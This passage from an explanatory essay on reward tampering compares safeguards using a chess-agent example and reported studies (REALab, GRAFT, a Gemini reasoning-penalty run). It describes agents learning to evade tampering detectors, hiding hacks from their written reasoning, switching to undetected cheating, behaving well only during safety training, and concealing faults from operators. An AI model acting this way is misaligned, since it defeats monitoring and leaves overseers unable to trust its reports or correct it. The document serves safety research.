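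Even the safer setting limits only the risk per game. Over 1,000 games, the chance of at least one seizure is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. One seizure may be enough if the agent can make it permanent.

At this setting, accidents and misreadings can also be at most ten times as common as they are among people. An agent that ranks actions by real wins would put tampering near the bottom anyway, so quantilization mostly makes it play somewhat worse.

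Risk aversion helps only if the agent is unsure what its reward stands for. Suppose the chess agent can't tell whether its reward stands for wins or for the signal itself, and it judges each plan by its worst plausible outcome. Honest play is worth 0.6 per game either way. Seizing the sensor is worth 1 if the signal counts, but only 0.5 if wins count, because holding the sensor distracts the agent. The agent plays honestly because the worst case for seizing the sensor, 0.5, is lower than 0.6.

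Once the agent is sure that the reward signal itself is what counts, caution can push it toward tampering, because any honest game might end in a 0 while a sensor it controls always reads 1. It would then refrain only if it thought it plausible that someone would catch it. Risk aversion therefore delays the problem for an agent that is still learning what its reward stands for, and may make it worse for one that has decided it wants the signal.

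### Penalties for tampering

The effect of a penalty for tampering depends on how often the monitor catches the agent. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Training favours violations whenever their expected reward, after penalties, is higher than the expected reward for following the rules.

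For the chess agent, let d be the chance that the monitor detects a seizure and c the penalty. Seizing the sensor pays if

1 − d × c > 0.6

With a penalty of 1, a monitor that catches half of all seizures reduces the value of a seizure to 0.5, so honest play is better. If further training makes the agent harder to catch and the detection rate d falls to 25 per cent, a seizure is worth 0.75. Baum argues that more training can make a system less safe in this way. An agent trained this way may treat safety rules as obstacles to get around instead of evidence about what people want. Baum adds that separate safety training may not be enough, because an agent that can recognise such training may learn to respect the rules only during it.

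In the REALab results, the same penalty affected two agents differently. It reduced tampering from 6 to 2 per cent for the agent that learned from true rewards. That agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so the penalty only made it more careful. The agent that read its rewards from the blocks tampered in 84 per cent of episodes with the penalty and 78 per cent without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

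When Uesato and colleagues tried the detector on an agent that hadn't trained against it, it caught every episode with tampering. But the agent that did train against it learned to tamper undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. They suggest using such a detector to decide whether to deploy a system, and combining penalties with methods that remove the incentive to tamper.

Penalties can also hide the evidence that operators rely on. In a small Google training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model's use of hacking-related terms fell by 61 per cent, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of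 hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning would have risen from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to leave more hacks unmentioned. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

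Penalising the reasoning is a poor safeguard for almost any agent. If the agent wants the reward signal, it learns to leave its plans out of its reasoning. If it judges tampering a failure, it may stop writing down the weaknesses it notices, since a remark like "this test would accept a wrong answer" looks much like the start of a hack. If it has misread the task, the operators lose their best chance of spotting the misunderstanding.

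### Confining what the model learns from cheating

A monitor can be useful even if it doesn't influence the reward. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) use one to decide where in a neural network to store a learned behavior. They call their method GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning).

The method adds two groups of new neurons to a trained model, one permanent and one disposable. Both are active while the model practises. Training changes both groups unless the monitor flags an attempt as a hack, in which case it changes only the disposable group. The researchers also train the model with only the permanent group active, usually on separate tasks that don't allow hacks, so that it learns to work without the disposable group. At the end they delete the disposable group.

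The model receives the same reward whether or not the monitor flags an attempt, so evading the monitor earns no extra reward. If a detectable hack already earns full reward, the model also has little incentive to find an undetectable one.

In the main experiment, the model Qwen3-8B wrote code to solve arithmetic puzzles, along with a test for that code. It could cheat in three ways, and the monitor could detect only one of them. When penalized for detected cheating, the model stopped using the detectable method but cheated in another way in about 26 per cent of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor might have concluded that the model never cheated.

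With GRAFT, the model used the detectable kind of cheating in up to 38 per cent of attempts during training. After the researchers deleted the disposable neurons, it hardly cheated. In a version of the task that made cheating impossible, its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's. When the researchers trained both groups of neurons on everything and then deleted one group, the model still cheated in roughly 22 per cent of attempts, so the low rate of cheating depended on the routing.

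Ward and colleagues also trained the larger Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. They labelled only a fifth of the cheating sessions. When they later told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT version never did, while a version trained only on honest sessions cheated on about 30 per cent. Without that instruction, most methods produced little cheating and GRAFT had no clear advantage. They did only one training run per method, so small differences mean little.

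The method has several weaknesses:

- GRAFT often does worse at the intended task than a penalty does, since the disposable neurons may also hold useful skills.
- If the model cheats in every attempt, there is no honest work for training to strengthen.
- Deleting the disposable neurons may leave undetected cheating in place if it has little in common with the detected kind.
- In two of six experiments with toy tasks and a very small model, performance fell almost to zero when the researchers left out the extra training of the permanent group.

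The researchers chose tasks where penalties were known to fail and monitors with simple blind spots. They didn't measure how often this happens in practice or test monitors that are themselves language models.

GRAFT can remove cheating without removing a desire for reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) describes a model that sees it could hard-code the answers to some tests, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and solves the task properly. A monitor would have nothing to flag, so training would strengthen this way of thinking in the permanent neurons too. GRAFT therefore seems better suited to a model that tampers out of habit or misunderstanding than to one whose interest in its grader also guides its honest work.

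### Changing the objective

Designers can also try to give the agent a goal that tampering wouldn't help it achieve. Everitt and colleagues note that having the agent judge the future by its present reward function means dealing with conflicts between its present and later goals, and that goals tied to what the user intends are harder to specify and take more computation. Another option is the consistency condition, which forbids actions that would distort the evidence about the goal.

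For an agent that wants the signal, this is the most thorough remedy because it removes the reason to look for weaknesses, but it also depends on the most assumptions. Everitt and colleagues point out that their designs don't solve the problem of specifying a good reward function. The designs also assume that the agent has an explicit formula to change, which a trained network doesn't have.

An agent that already judges tampering a failure may not need a new objective, and may resist one. According to Everitt and colleagues, whether designers should make the agent ignore changes to its reward function depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

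### Telling the agent more

Information can help a well-meaning agent protect its own reward process. Suppose the chess agent wants to win and is still in training. A sensor that sticks at 1 during lost games would reinforce bad moves. Reporting the fault might distract the agent for one game and reduce its expected wins by 0.1. If the fault would otherwise lower its win rate by 1 percentage point for the next 100 games, the agent would lose one expected win by leaving it alone, so it has good reason to report the fault. The better the agent understands how its reward is produced, the more faults it can find.

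An agent has a reason to report a broken sensor only if an accurate reward process serves its goal. If a fault had given the agent the goal of losing, accurate rewards would train it to win, so it would have a reason not to report the sensor. An agent can judge tampering a failure and still hide problems from its operators.

An indifferent agent will neither exploit a fault nor report one. A small reward could encourage it to report faults, but someone would have to check the reports, since the agent could also earn the reward by inventing faults. Reminding the agent where the sensor is does little unless the agent also has a reason to be careful. Backups, physical guards and penalties for collisions are more useful.

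Clearer instructions are the natural remedy when an agent has misunderstood its task. The chess model that used an engine in all 20 runs stopped once its instructions defined "your own ability". Clearer instructions are much less effective with an agent that wants the reward signal, because it may treat a new rule mainly as information about what the grader will check. If the instructions describe the monitor in detail, they may help that agent avoid it.

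### The cost of guessing wrong

Operators rarely know for certain which kind of agent they have, and its behaviour can mislead them. An agent can behave well while reasoning about its grader, as Meinke's model with the hard-coded answers does, or exploit its reward without any concept of reward, as the boat that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners did.

The chess agent's sensor shows how much a wrong guess can cost. Suppose telling the agent about a flaw costs the operators 10 if it exploits the flaw and gains them 1 if it reports it (both figures are illustrative). If p is the chance that the agent wants the signal, telling it pays when

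(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 > 0

which means that p has to be below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. At p = 20 per cent, telling the agent has an expected cost of 1.2. At p = 5 per cent, it has an expected gain of 0.45.

The limit is lower if the agent might be indifferent and do nothing with the information. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the agent is indifferent, the chance that it wants the signal must be below 0.7/11, or about 6.4 per cent.

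A test can make it worthwhile to tell the agent. Suppose the operators start at 20 per cent and use a test that 30 per cent of signal-wanting agents pass, compared with 95 per cent of the others. After a pass, the chance that the agent wants the signal is

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.07

This is below the limit, so telling the agent now has a small expected gain of about 0.2. But the test results have to be reliable, and Højmark and colleagues' measure of reward-seeking could supply only part of the evidence.

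The limit also depends on the stakes. If the operators can limit the damage from an exploited flaw to 2, telling the agent is worthwhile up to p = 1/3. If an unreported flaw would cause them a loss of 10 and they have no other way to find out when it causes trouble, a report is worth 10 and the limit rises to 1/2. Limiting the damage first therefore makes it easier to be open with an agent whose goals are uncertain.

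The table assumes that the operators have identified the agent correctly. It also assumes that the agent that judges tampering a failure has the goal its designers intended.

| Safeguard | Tampering is a success | Tampering is a failure | Indifferent to tampering | Misread the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the reward process | Helps until the agent finds a way in | Does little; backfires if it hides faults | Helps prevent accidents | Helps, but leaves the mistake uncorrected |
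| Shorten the horizon | Helps if tampering takes time to pay off | Backfires by weakening the motive to protect the goal | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Cap the total value of reward | Helps if honest work nearly reaches the cap and tampering is risky | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Decoupled approval | Helps during training if tampering raises all ratings equally | Does little | Does little about accidents | Helps if ratings expose the mistake |
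| Quantilization | Helps for a limited number of choices | Costs some performance | Limits accidents | Limits the mistake |
| Risk aversion | Helps while the agent doubts what reward stands for; may backfire later | Does little | Does nothing | Does little |
| Penalise detected tampering | Backfires if the agent can learn to evade detection | Does little | Helps by making the agent careful | Helps if the agent learns what was wrong |
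| Penalise written reasoning | Backfires by hiding plans | Backfires by discouraging reports | Does nothing useful | Backfires by hiding the mistake |
| GRAFT | Helps against learned cheating; may leave the desire for reward | Does little | Does little | Helps remove the resulting habit |
| Change the objective | Helps if designers can specify and install it | Unnecessary; the agent may resist | Helps if the new goal includes care | Does little unless it clarifies the task |
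| Explain how reward is produced | Backfires by revealing weaknesses | Helps the agent report faults | Does little without a reason to report | Helps if it clears up the mistake |
| Give clearer instructions | Does little; backfires if they describe the monitor | Does little | Does little | Helps |
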